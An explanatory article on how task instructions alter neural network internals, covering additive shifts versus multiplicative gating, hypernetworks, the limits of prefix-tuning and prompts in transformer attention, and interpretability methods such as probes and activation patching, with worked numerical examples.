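# How task instructions and goals change the internal representations of neural networks

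## What it means for a task to change a representation

A neural network can receive the same photograph twice, once with the question "Are there people?" and once with "How many people?", and correctly answer "yes" the first time and "four" the second. The network's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same both times. Only the question differs, and it changes the numbers that the network computes on the way from the photograph to the answer. Researchers who study task-dependent representations want to know how the question changes those intermediate numbers, and whether the change explains why the network detects people in one case and counts them in the other. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave both prompts to three models that accept images and text, using the same 1,000 photographs each time.

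The intermediate numbers may not have to change much. A network might work out everything about the photograph regardless of the question and select the relevant part at the very end. This looks easy for the two questions about people, since a count also settles whether there are any. Late selection should become harder when a network has many tasks and few units, as Thorat, Aldegheri and colleagues (2019) describe in *Modulation of early visual processing alleviates capacity limits in solving multiple tasks*. Such a network may not have room for every feature that some task might need, in which case its early stages have to extract different features for different tasks.

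### Units, layers and activations

Neural networks are built from *units*. The most common kind, described by Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019) in *Neural network models and deep learning*, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the unit's bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. One popular function, the rectifier, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit's output is its *activation* for that input. Without the nonlinear function, a deep stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

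A *layer* is a set of units at the same stage of processing. Their activations, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, and the *representation* of an input in that layer is the pattern of activations that encodes it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that single units often respond strongly to several concepts that humans see as unrelated. Researchers therefore tend to look for a *feature*, meaning a property of the input such as the presence of a face, in a direction across many units.

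### How a task signal gets in

A *task signal* is whatever tells the network which task applies: a cue vector, an instruction in words, or a few worked examples. (An engineer could instead train a separate network for each task, and none of them would need a signal. But the number of networks then grows with the number of tasks, and nothing that two tasks have in common carries over.)

Small networks usually get a cue vector. Thorat and colleagues trained networks to report whether a particular object was in an image, and their cue had one entry per possible object, with a 1 for the object in question and 0 everywhere else. Such a vector is *one-hot*. The simplest way to use a cue is to add its effect to what the layer receives:

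h = f(Wx + b(task))

Here x is the vector of numbers from the layer below or from the image. W is the matrix of weights, with one row per unit, so Wx contains the units' weighted sums. The vector b(task) has one number per unit and depends on the task but not on the photograph. The nonlinear function f acts on each entry separately, and h is the resulting vector of activations.

Many network designers append the task cue to the input instead of adding an explicit b(task). *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an article on networks that process one source of information in the context of another, shows that the two are equivalent. If c is the cue and V holds the weights on its entries, multiplying the enlarged weight matrix by the joined vector (x, c) gives Wx + Vc. Vc depends only on the task, so it serves as b(task). With a one-hot cue, Vc is a single column of V, so V stores one vector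 per task.

The alternative is to multiply:

h = g(task) × f(Wx)

The symbols x, W, f and h are defined as before. The new term, g(task), is again a vector with one number per unit, and the multiplication is entry by entry. A factor of 1 leaves a unit's activation unchanged, a factor of 2 doubles it, and a factor of 0 sets it to 0 for that task.

Adding b(task) is an *additive shift*. Multiplying by g(task) is *multiplicative gating*, which sets how strongly a unit's feature contributes to the representation. Suppose a single unit with a rectifier has weighted sums of 2 and 5 for two photographs. With b(task) = 1, the activations become 3 and 6, and the gap between them is still 3. With g(task) = 2, they become 4 and 10, and the gap doubles to 6. With g(task) = 0, both are zero, and the unit no longer distinguishes the photographs.

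However, adding b(task) produces a pure shift in the output only where f passes the shift on unchanged. With b(task) = −4, the totals are −2 and 1, and the rectifier turns the −2 into 0, so the gap shrinks from 3 to 1.

Networks can use gains and biases at once. Thorat and colleagues compute each layer's gains and biases from the cue, as g = Gc and b = Bc, and train the matrices G and B along with W. Fixing every gain at 1 recovers the additive formula, and fixing every bias at 0 recovers the multiplicative one. They adapted the scheme from neuroscience, where researchers studying attention have found that the task alters the gain of neurons and, to a lesser degree, their bias. *Feature-wise transformations* uses "gating" only for factors between 0 and 1, but a looser sense that allows any factor is more convenient for comparing experiments.

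A language model instead receives its task signal as text in the input sequence, next to the material that the text is about. A question such as "How many people are in this image?" enters in the same way as any other sentence. Nobody has built in a b(task) or a g(task) for it, so the model must have learned any resulting shifting or scaling in training.

### Transformers, and two other designs

Barez and colleagues describe the transformer as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector for each one. In models that accept photographs, an image encoder supplies further vectors, which the model processes together with those for the text. Each token then has a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer acts on it by addition:

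stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feedforward output

At any depth, then, the stream is the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. (The equation leaves out a normalisation step, which rescales the vector before a component reads it. Barez and colleagues treat that step as a reweighting of the contributions.)

An *attention head* copies information from other tokens to the current one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in models that produce text one token at a time. The head computes a query vector from the current token's stream, and a key vector from the stream of every token up to and including the current one. The dot product of the query and each key is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights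 that sum to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which are linear transformations of their streams, applies another linear transformation, and adds the result to the current token's stream. A layer runs many heads in parallel and sums their outputs.

The *feedforward layer* comes after the heads. For each token separately, it multiplies the stream by a matrix that typically expands it into a much larger set of units, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original size.

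The words of an instruction can therefore affect the activations at other tokens only through attention heads. Because the heads in these models read only the current and earlier positions, the order of the prompt matters. If the question follows the photograph, the activations are identical for both questions at the photograph's positions and remain so until the two wordings diverge. If the question comes first, the activations at the photograph's positions can differ too. In either order, the last token of the prompt can draw on everything before it, and the model's answer starts from there. Cheng and Kriegeskorte took their measurements at that token, which they describe as the conventional choice.

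Many experiments with task cues use other designs, such as *recurrent networks*. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at the next time step, so it carries an internal state forward as new inputs arrive. Kriegeskorte and Golan note that unfolding such a network in time gives an ordinary feedforward network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer.

A *convolutional network*, often used for images, applies each of its small feature detectors at every location, producing a map of where that detector's pattern occurs. A task signal that acts feature by feature applies one scaling factor and one shift to each whole map.

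### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone records the activations for the photographs under both questions and finds that they differ. This difference could be used to support three claims. The first is that the activations contain information about which question came with the photograph. The second is that the question changed how the network represents the photographs. The third and strongest is that this change caused the different answers. An earlier claim can be true even when a later one is false, so establishing one does not establish the next.

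*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small example network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit computes i + j, a second computes i + j + k, and a third copies k. The network outputs the second unit's activation. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden activations are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. One can read k from the third unit without error, but that unit doesn't affect the output. Changing its activation from 4 to 100 leaves the output at 9.

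The original example is about arithmetic, but k could also be a code for the task. The copying unit would then contain perfect information about the task but have no influence on the output. The task affects the output through another unit, whose value is a poor guide to the task because a 9 is compatible with many values of k. Changing k from 4 to 6 adds 2 to that unit's value for every i and j. This additive shift changes every answer but preserves the differences between inputs.

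Researchers can test whether task information is present in a model's activations with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property, here the task, from those activations. They fit the probe on some runs and test it on others. If it beats chance, the information is there in a form that a simple readout can use. This test is rather easy to pass when the instruction is in the prompt, because the words of the instruction are part of the input and should leave some trace. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that activation vectors have so many dimensions that probes run a considerable risk of picking up spurious correlations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) judges pictures of attention weights far too weak a basis for conclusions about how information flows through a network, so a head that puts most of its weight on the word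 "many" may or may not matter to the count.

Researchers have to compare many inputs to find out whether the task changes how a network represents them. One photograph shown with two different questions gives two vectors, but the difference between them doesn't show whether other photographs moved the same way. With a thousand photographs, researchers can measure *representational geometry*, the pattern of distances between the photographs' representations. If changing the question moves every representation by the same amount in the same direction, the distances stay the same, though a probe could still identify perfectly which question was asked. If photographs with similar numbers of people move closer together under the counting question, the network has reorganised its representation of the photographs around the task. "The task changed the representation" can mean either of these, and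 the second is a much stronger claim.

Only an intervention, not a probe or a map of distances, can establish that the change causes the behaviour. In *ablation*, researchers remove or neutralise a component and see what the network can no longer do. In *activation patching*, they replace activations in one run with activations from another. For the photographs, they could record the activations at some layer under "How many people?" and place them in a run with the question "Are there people?". If the model now replies with a number, those activations were enough, in that context, to switch the task. Interventions need more specialised data than probes do, which helps explain why probes are so common.

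Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can reveal one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Ablation is especially prone to this problem. If removing a component doesn't reduce the network's performance, the component may have been unused, or other components may have compensated for its loss.

Mathematical analysis can also help answer these questions by proving what a shift or a gate can do in a network of a given form, whatever its weights. Only measurements and interventions can show which of those possibilities a particular trained network uses.

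## Mathematical analysis: what adding and multiplying can each achieve

Start with a network that has no nonlinear functions, and let the task signal enter by addition. With two layers of weights, the output is

y = W₂(W₁x + b(task)) = W₂W₁x + W₂b(task)

The task appears only in the last term, which doesn't contain x, so changing the task moves the output by the same amount for every input. Raising an input feature by 1 changes the output by an amount that depends only on W₂W₁, which is the same for all tasks. Adding more linear layers doesn't change this, since a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single layer can.

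A very small problem is enough to defeat such a network. Suppose x1 and x2 are each −1 or +1, and the network has to report x1 in task A and x2 in task B. The cue has two entries, cA and cB, which are 1 and 0 in task A and 0 and 1 in task B. A linear network with an added cue can only compute

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + s(task)

Task A needs w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, and task B needs the reverse. The compromise with the lowest squared error sets both weights to ½ and ignores the cue. The output is then correct when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ. The network still can't do both tasks if only the sign of the output has to be correct, because whatever the shifts, task A needs w1 > |w2| and task B needs w2 > |w1|, and these can't both hold.

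Multiplying the inputs by the cue solves the problem immediately:

y = cA·x1 + cB·x2

In task A this is x1, and in task B it is x2.

The linear limit also matters in practice, because some recurrent networks have no nonlinear function between time steps, which makes them efficient to train on parallel hardware. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider tracking whether a string has so far contained an odd or even number of 1s. Each new 1 must switch the state from "even" to "odd" or from "odd" to "even". No single vector can make both switches when added to the state, but multiplying the state by −1 at every 1 does. They prove that a network whose update multiplies the input with the state can simulate any finite-state machine, though the full update needs H²D weights for H hidden units and D input entries.

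### Gating by addition

A nonlinear function removes the limit. Write ReLU for the rectifier, and consider a network with two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 1 − 2cB)

h2 = ReLU(x2 + 1 − 2cA)

y = h1 + h2 − 1

The cue enters only by addition, yet the network gives the right answer in all eight cases:

| Task | x1 | x2 | Total into unit 1 | Total into unit 2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
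| A | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| A | +1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| A | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In task A, the cue subtracts 2 from the second unit's total. That total is now 0 or −2, and the rectifier outputs 0 for both, so x2 no longer affects the output. In task B the same thing happens to x1, so the addition acts as a gate.

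This gate only works for inputs of the expected size. If x2 = 3 in task A, the second unit's total is 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so h2 = 2 and the irrelevant input affects the output. With x1 = +1, the output is 3 instead of +1. With x1 = −1, it is +1 instead of −1, so even the sign is wrong. The multiplicative network still outputs x1 exactly, because it multiplies x2 by 0.

Larger shifts can fix this particular leak. If the inputs never leave the range from −M to M, the following network is exact over the whole range:

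h1 = ReLU(x1 + M − 2M·cB)

h2 = ReLU(x2 + M − 2M·cA)

y = h1 + h2 − M

When M = 1, this is the original network. When M = 3 and x2 = 3, the second unit's total in task A is 3 + 3 − 6 = 0, so the gate stays shut.

However, no choice of weights and shifts works for inputs of every size. The rectifier never enlarges the difference between two totals, so changing a unit's shift changes its activation by at most the same amount. The later layers multiply this change by fixed weights, so its effect on the output has a limit that doesn't depend on x. But the correct outputs for the two tasks differ by x1 − x2, which has no limit if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the original two-unit network, switching tasks can change the output by at most 2. For x1 = −1 and x2 = 3, the correct output changes by 4, from −1 to 3, but the network's output only changes from 1 to 3.

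In a linear network, an added signal changes the output by the same amount for every input. With rectifiers, the change can depend on the input, but only up to a limit. The effect of a multiplied signal can keep growing with the input.

### Appended cues and scale-and-shift layers

Appending the cue to the input, also called concatenation, is equivalent to adding a task-dependent bias. The two-unit network is an example. Its equations for h1 and h2 result when the input vector is (x1, x2, cA, cB), the first unit has weights (1, 0, 0, −2), the second has weights (0, 1, −2, 0), and both have a bias of 1.

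The same holds for recurrent networks. Jaech and Ostendorf (2017), in *Improving Context Aware Language Models*, write out the equations for a language model that receives a context vector, such as a code for the online forum a comment came from, along with every word. Appending the context to each word's vector adds the same term to the hidden units' totals at every time step. (They also tried rescaling the hidden units' inputs, which helped the model to identify the forum but did not give the best word predictions.)

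An appended cue has an additive effect at the layer where it enters, before the nonlinear function. After that, its effect need not be additive and is limited only by what the rest of the network can compute.

A *scale-and-shift layer* applies a gain and a bias together:

output = γ(task) × input + β(task)

where γ and β contain one number per feature. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, used such layers to answer questions about pictures of simple solid shapes. A recurrent network read the question and produced γ and β, and the image network had no other access to the question. Their γ could be negative, which reverses a feature, and a rectifier followed each of these layers, so that β could set a threshold. Perez and colleagues found that 76% of the β values in the trained network were negative, which suggests that it used its shifts partly to block activations. (Training with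 only scales or only shifts cost them little accuracy.)

Adding and multiplying also differ when the input or the task signal is absent. Kay and Phillips (2018), in *Contrasting information theoretic decompositions of modulatory and arithmetic interactions*, compare ways for a single unit to combine a driving input r with a context c. Under r + c, a strong context affects the output even if r is 0. Under r × c, a context of 0 blocks the input. They also study r + rc, which equals r(1 + c). In this form, a context of 0 leaves the input unchanged, and context has no effect without input. Some scale-and-shift layers use this form for their scales. For example, *A Unified Resolution-Conditioned Framework for Orthogonal Line-Scanning Image Fusion* (2026) multiplies each feature by 1 + γ and then adds β, which it describes as moving the operating point of the nonlinear functions that follow. If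 such a function is smooth, this shift acts as a graded version of the additive gate, because the slope at the operating point determines how strongly small changes in the input get through.

### Networks that generate weights

Scale-and-shift layers treat each feature separately, so they can turn a feature up or down but can't send it to a different unit. A *hypernetwork*, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, can do this because it can produce a whole new weight matrix for each task. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that matrix has a million weights, while a scale-and-shift layer needs 2,000 numbers per task.

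Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, put all these designs into one formula. With x as the input and z as the context, which may be a task cue, a *multiplicative layer* computes

f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b

W is now a three-dimensional array, with one weight for every combination of a context entry, an input entry and an output. Collecting the terms gives (zᵀW + V)x + (zᵀU + b). The first bracket is a weight matrix and the second is a bias. Both depend on the context, so this is a layer whose weights come from a simple hypernetwork. If W is 0, only the bias depends on the context, and the formula describes an appended cue. If the first bracket is a diagonal matrix, the context scales each feature separately.

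The worked example also fits the formula. If z = (cA, cB), W pairs cA with x1 and cB with x2, and everything else is zero, the layer outputs cA·x1 + cB·x2, which is the dot product of the cue and the input.

### What multiplication adds

Jayakumar and colleagues prove that replacing each linear layer of a ReLU network with a multiplicative one strictly enlarges the set of functions such networks can compute exactly. The new set contains the old one because setting W to 0 turns a multiplicative layer into an ordinary one. It is strictly larger because it also includes x², which a multiplicative layer can output when the same number x is both input and context. An ordinary ReLU network with one input can't compute x² exactly, because its graph is made of finitely many straight segments and x² is curved everywhere.

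(The published proof is slightly different, and has a gap. It argues that every rectifier unit with a nonzero input weight puts a kink in the network's output, whereas x² has no kinks. But kinks can cancel: ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is simply x. The argument from straight segments avoids this problem, so the theorem stands.)

The theorem limits networks that have to compute z·x exactly when the context z varies continuously. It matters less for switching between tasks. If the list of tasks is finite and the inputs come from a known range, an ordinary ReLU network can contain a separate subnetwork for each task and use large negative shifts to turn off all but one. The network then computes exactly what the remaining subnetwork would compute on its own, although it has to grow with the number of tasks.

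Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks can already approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes, so multiplication doesn't extend what a sufficiently large network can approximate. They also note that a strange enough activation function would work just as well for enlarging the set of functions that networks can represent exactly. They favor multiplication because the functions it adds to that set, such as gating and dot products, are ones that networks often need.

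Their evidence on efficiency is experimental. They trained both kinds of network on simple functions of two inputs and counted the parameters needed to reach a given error. For gating and dot products, the count seemed to grow exponentially with the size of the input in ordinary networks, and only quadratically in multiplicative ones. For addition, the ordinary networks did better. These counts describe what 6,000 training steps achieved, which is different from what a network of a given size could represent. The dot product shows the difference, because

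x·z = ((x + z)² − (x − z)²) / 4

Each square depends on a single number, and a group of ReLU units can approximate its curve with short straight segments. A dot product of d pairs of numbers needs 2d such groups, with somewhat shorter segments as d grows, so the total number of units rises only as a modest power of d. If the measured growth really is exponential, training must be failing to find much smaller solutions.

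Another of their experiments also suggests that multiplication helps with learning. They trained networks on 20, 40 or 60 tasks at once, half of them straight lines and half sine waves. A network with a multiplicative last layer fitted the tasks better than one with the cue appended to its input. This comparison is hard to interpret, because the cue entered at the last layer in one network and at the first layer in the other. But the multiplicative network also beat a network with a separate last layer for every task. Separate last layers already give each task its own weights, so multiplication can have added very little to the functions the network could represent. Its advantage presumably came from training the multiplicative layer on all the tasks, whereas each separate layer learned only from its own.

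### The price of adding

*On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (Galanti and Wolf, 2020) proves a result about the efficiency of two ways to use a description of the task. In the first, another network turns the description into a vector, which the main network receives appended to its input. In the second, that other network generates all the main network's weights. The paper points out that the first design is a special case of the second, equivalent to generating only the biases of the first layer.

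Suppose the input has m1 dimensions, the task description has m2, and the largest acceptable error is ε. For functions whose slopes stay below a fixed limit, and under some technical assumptions, a main network with generated weights needs on the order of ε^(−m1) parameters, as many as it would need for a single task. A main network with an appended vector of fixed length needs at least on the order of ε^(−(m1 + m2)). If m1 = m2 = 2 and ε = 0.1, then ignoring constant factors, the main network needs 100 parameters with generated weights and at least 10,000 with an appended vector.

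These figures leave out the second network, which may be enormous. A further theorem by Galanti and Wolf covers the total, but it also assumes that the right weights depend on the task through a small number of smooth features. In the same example, the total is then about 200 for generated weights and still at least 10,000 for the appended vector. The bounds concern the hardest functions in a broad class and descriptions that vary continuously, so they may not apply to a network with a handful of separate tasks. They also don't cover scale-and-shift layers, which generate more than biases but much less than all the weights. Galanti and Wolf caution that training may not find an efficient solution even when one provably exists, though hypernetworks did better in their experiments.

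Adding can still produce a wide range of functions, though it may require many hidden units. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, took a network with one hidden layer, left all its weights at random values, and trained only the biases of the hidden units. They prove that if the layer is wide enough, such a network can almost certainly approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. The idea is that a huge random layer will contain, by chance, a small group of units that nearly computes the desired function, and negative biases can silence all the others.

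The proof requires extremely wide networks, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, but a smaller one worked in their experiments. They took a network with 32,000 hidden units and one fixed set of random weights, and learned a separate set of biases for each of seven image classification tasks. On most of the tasks, it did about as well as a network of the same size with all its parameters trained, with 32,000 trained parameters per task instead of about 25 million. A one-hot task cue could supply these biases, so a purely additive task signal can turn one fixed set of weights into seven different classifiers.

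### The answer depends on where one measures

In the proof by Williams and colleagues, the task signal is only added, but it switches units on and off. Whether this counts as adding or multiplying depends on where in the network one looks.

In the two-unit network, switching from task A to task B subtracts 2 from the first unit's total before the rectifier and adds 2 to the second's. This additive shift is the same for all four inputs, so the distances between them don't change. After the rectifier, the distances can depend on the task. The inputs (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), which differ only in x2, are 2 apart before the rectifier in both tasks. After it, they are 0 apart in task A, where x2 is irrelevant, and 2 apart in task B. A researcher would therefore find that the task leaves the representational geometry unchanged if they recorded the totals, but reorganises it if they recorded the activations.

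Multiplication can also be mistaken for addition. If a unit has an activation of 5 for every input, doubling it for one task shifts the next layer's totals by the same vector whatever the input is.

Every layer of a transformer updates the residual stream by addition, but the effect of an instruction need not be an additive shift, because the vector a layer adds can depend on the instruction and the rest of the input together. Even a vector that is the same for every input can turn units in the next feedforward layer on or off, and attention introduces further multiplications.

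## Mathematical analysis: how a prompt acts through attention

An instruction reaches later tokens only through attention heads, so its effect begins with what one extra token does to one head. Let q be the current token's query vector, and k(j) and v(j) the key and value vectors of token j. If the keys have d entries and the head reads n tokens, then

s(j) = q·k(j) / √d

w(j) = exp(s(j)) / Z

output = w(1)v(1) + w(2)v(2) + … + w(n)v(n)

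Here s(j) is token j's score, w(j) is its weight, and Z is the sum of exp(s(j)) over all n tokens.

Now put one more token, the prefix, in front of these n content tokens, and hold the query and the content tokens' keys and values fixed. If E is the exponential of the prefix's score, the denominator grows from Z to Z + E. The prefix gets the weight a = E/(Z + E), and the weight of content token j becomes

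exp(s(j)) / (Z + E) = (1 − a) × w(j)

because Z/(Z + E) = 1 − a. Adding up the weighted values gives

new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × prefix value

Suppose the old output is (2, 0), the prefix value is (0, 4) and a = 0.25. The new output is 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (1.5, 1). If two content tokens had weights of 0.6 and 0.4, they now have 0.45 and 0.30. Each has lost a quarter of its weight, so their ratio is still 1.5.

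The prefix therefore scales the old output and adds a term to it. If a is the same for two inputs, the added term moves both outputs equally and the scaling brings them closer together. For example, old outputs of (2, 0) and (6, 0) are 4 apart, and the new ones, (1.5, 1) and (4.5, 1), are 3 apart.

But *a* depends on the query, so it usually differs between inputs. Another input might have the same old output, (2, 0), but a query that matches the prefix's key better, so that *a* = 0.5. Its new output is (1, 2). The head gave both inputs the same output before the prefix was added, and now it gives them different outputs.

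He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derive the same formula for prefixes of any length. Here a is the total attention weight on the prefix, and the prefix value is an average of the prefix tokens' values, weighted by how attention is divided among them. They note that this computation resembles a small feedforward network in which each prefix token acts as one hidden unit. The query is multiplied by a matrix of prefix keys, and the result goes through a nonlinear function (the softmax) and is then multiplied by a matrix of prefix values.

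### The claim that a prefix can only bias a head

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) used this formula to derive strong limits on *prefix-tuning*, in which engineers freeze a model's weights and train vectors that are placed before the input at every layer. The limits also apply to written prompts, because every written prompt corresponds to some such prefix. They concluded that a prefix can't change how a head divides its attention among the content tokens, and can only bias the head's output toward a vector that doesn't depend on the content. Training the weights can change how the head divides its attention, because it can change the queries and keys.

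Their first experiment used a transformer with one layer and one head, which they trained to sort ten digits into ascending order. It got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. After they retrained all its weights on descending order, its accuracy on that task was 85%. When they instead trained only a prefix vector for descending order, accuracy was 0%. The head had learned to put most of its attention on the smallest remaining numbers, and the prefix did not change that pattern.

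A prefix worked much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order, sort them in descending order, add 1 to each digit, or add 2, without indicating which task applied. The model picked among the four roughly at random. A prefix trained for one task then raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. They suggest that the heads compute the answers to all four tasks in parallel, and that the bias from the prefix determines which answer the feedforward layer passes on. This would be the additive gate described in the previous section, with the prefix replacing the cue.

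They also trained prefixes for two new tasks on a 40-layer model. The prefix reached 93% accuracy on sorting the digits in ascending order and then adding 1 to each, which combines two skills the model had already been trained on. Accuracy was 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which requires a skill that was not in the model's training.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related limit for one-layer transformers with fixed weights. Under some assumptions about the weights, no trained prompt can make the transformer reproduce certain datasets. The dataset in the proof has two examples that share a token, and the formula for a single head suggests why this is a problem. In the first layer, the shared token has the same query in both examples, so the prefix value is also the same, even for a long prefix. The prefix can only move the two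 outputs along straight lines toward that common point. It can't swap them, for example, because the common point would have to lie both beyond the second output as seen from the first and beyond the first as seen from the second.

These results concern the weights that a model happens to have. Petrov and colleagues also proved that one can build a transformer in which a single trained vector fixes the response to every possible one-token input. Such a transformer simply looks up the answer in the vector, so it never needs a new attention pattern. They argue that real models don't work this way. (They became more cautious about the overall claim, too. The first version of their abstract called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than training all the weights, and the conference version replaced "strictly" with "potentially".)

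### What happens in deeper layers and with longer prefixes

The derivation held the content tokens' keys and values fixed. This is accurate for the first layer, but every later layer receives vectors that the prefix has already altered. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that a prefix in one layer can change the attention pattern of the next.

A prefix in the first layer can even reverse which of two tokens gets more attention in the second. Suppose the second layer scores each token by the dot product of its first-layer output with the current token's, leaving out the residual stream, the feedforward layer and any further weights. Without a prefix, the current token and token 1 both have the output (2, 0) and token 2 has (0, 2), so the scores are 4 for token 1 and 0 for token 2. With a first-layer prefix whose value is (0, 6) and a = 0.5 for every token, the outputs become (1, 3) for the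 current token and token 1, and (0, 4) for token 2. The scores are then 10 for token 1 and 12 for token 2, so token 2 gets the larger weight, even though the prefix left the ratios between the first-layer attention weights on the other tokens unchanged.

Petrov and colleagues maintain that a limit remains, because the part of the score that compares the two tokens' contents still uses the original weights and changes only in size. The new preference comes from comparing the prefix value with each token's content. This limits how a prefix can redirect attention, but it is a much weaker limit than being unable to redirect attention at all.

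Long prefixes also weaken the claim. With one prefix vector, the bias always points toward the same vector, but with many, the head averages their values with weights that depend on the query. If a head's queries all have the same length and the prefix has long keys pointing in many directions, the softmax puts almost all the weight on the prefix tokens whose keys are closest in direction to the query, so the output is roughly the value stored there. With enough prefix tokens, the head can approximate any continuous function of the query, provided that the model's weights let the prefix set its keys and values separately. The ratios of attention among the content tokens stay the same, but those tokens contribute little to the output because a, the prefix's total share of attention, is close to 1.

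The same three researchers later argued for a universality result of this kind in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024). Such a result requires suitable weights. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined in 2023, the distribution of attention over the prefix tokens hardly changed from input to input, so those prefixes used little of the freedom that a long prefix has in theory.

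*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a case where a model's training limits what a prefix can do. The model learned to predict coin flips, with each coin's probability of heads p drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After h heads and t tails, an ideal predictor gives each value of p a plausibility proportional to p^h (1 − p)^t, which has a single peak. If a new task involves only two kinds of coin, one that usually lands heads and one that usually lands tails, the right starting belief has two peaks, and no sequence of earlier flips can produce it. Trained prefix vectors are less restricted than flips and improved the predictions, but they could not make them optimal.

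For large language models, there is also a measurement that conflicts with the 2023 explanation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, report that prefixes significantly change the attention patterns of deep models, and change them more as the prefix gets longer. Yet prefix-tuning still performed badly on these models, so an inability to change attention can't be the reason. (Some of the measured change might only be attention moving from the content to the prefix, which happens in a single head too. They themselves link the effect of length to a larger a.)

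Wang and colleagues blame a trade-off instead. The prefix's attention weight, *a*, grows with the length of the prefix and shrinks with the length of the input, so a long prefix or a long input leaves the other with little influence. They moved the trained component outside the softmax so it no longer competed with the content for attention weight, and their method beat prefix-tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points in six settings.

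The same arithmetic applies to a written instruction. If an instruction token has a score of 3 and 100 content tokens each have a score of 0, a is about 20/120, or 0.17. With 10,000 content tokens, it is 0.002. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*) trained a small language model to find the relevant document among many in its prompt, and observed this kind of dilution. As the collection grew, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. A trained model can counteract dilution by giving the important tokens higher scores, but it has to keep raising them as the text gets longer.

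### How an added vector becomes a gain

Suppose a head attends to the instruction and adds a task vector to the current token's residual stream. This vector can act as a shift or as a gain, depending on how later layers process the stream.

Many recent language models have *gated feedforward layers*. A unit in such a layer computes two weighted sums of the stream, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results:

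h = f(g·x) × (u·x)

The vectors g and u hold the unit's weights, and x is the stream. Consider the earlier problem, in which a network has to report x1 in task A and x2 in task B. Let the stream have the four entries (x1, x2, cA, cB), with the last two at 0 until a head adds (0, 0, 1, 0) for task A or (0, 0, 0, 1) for task B. With a rectifier as f, two gated units are enough:

y = ReLU(cA) × x1 + ReLU(cB) × x2

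This gives x1 in task A and x2 in task B, for inputs of any size. The head only adds a vector, but the layer uses that vector as a multiplicative gate, which avoids the limit on added signals in an ordinary rectifier layer. Trained models usually have a smooth function instead of the rectifier, and their gates may respond to the content as well as the task, so gains in practice are unlikely to be this clean.

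Normalisation also turns addition into scaling. A common version subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned factor and offset to each entry. If the stream is (3, −3, 0, 0), adding the task vector (0, 0, 4, −4) leaves the mean at 0 but raises the standard deviation from 2.12 to 3.54. Ignoring the learned factors and offsets, the first entry after normalisation falls from 1.41 to 0.85, so it is multiplied by 0.6 even though the task vector has a 0 in that position. With a stream of (30, −30, 0, 0), the same entry would shrink by less than 1%, so the gain depends on the input. Unlike a gated unit, normalisation applies the same gain to every entry, so it can't strengthen one feature relative to another.

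Adding a task vector to the stream can also redirect attention, and so gate the tokens, because the next layer computes its queries from the altered stream. If the new query raises token j's score by δ(j), the head multiplies that token's weight by exp(δ(j)) and then rescales all the weights to sum to one. For example, if the weights are again 0.6 and 0.4, and the task adds nothing to the first score and 1.1 to the second, the weights become proportional to 0.6 and 1.2, since exp(1.1) is about 3. Rescaling gives 0.33 and 0.67.

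### Sinks and gates inside the attention layer

An attention head has to distribute a total weight of one, even if none of the tokens is useful for the task at hand. Some models get around this by adding an extra term to the softmax denominator:

w(j) = exp(s(j)) / (Z + E)

The remaining weight, a = E/(Z + E), is not assigned to any token. According to Gollapudi and colleagues, the documentation of gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, describes such a mechanism.

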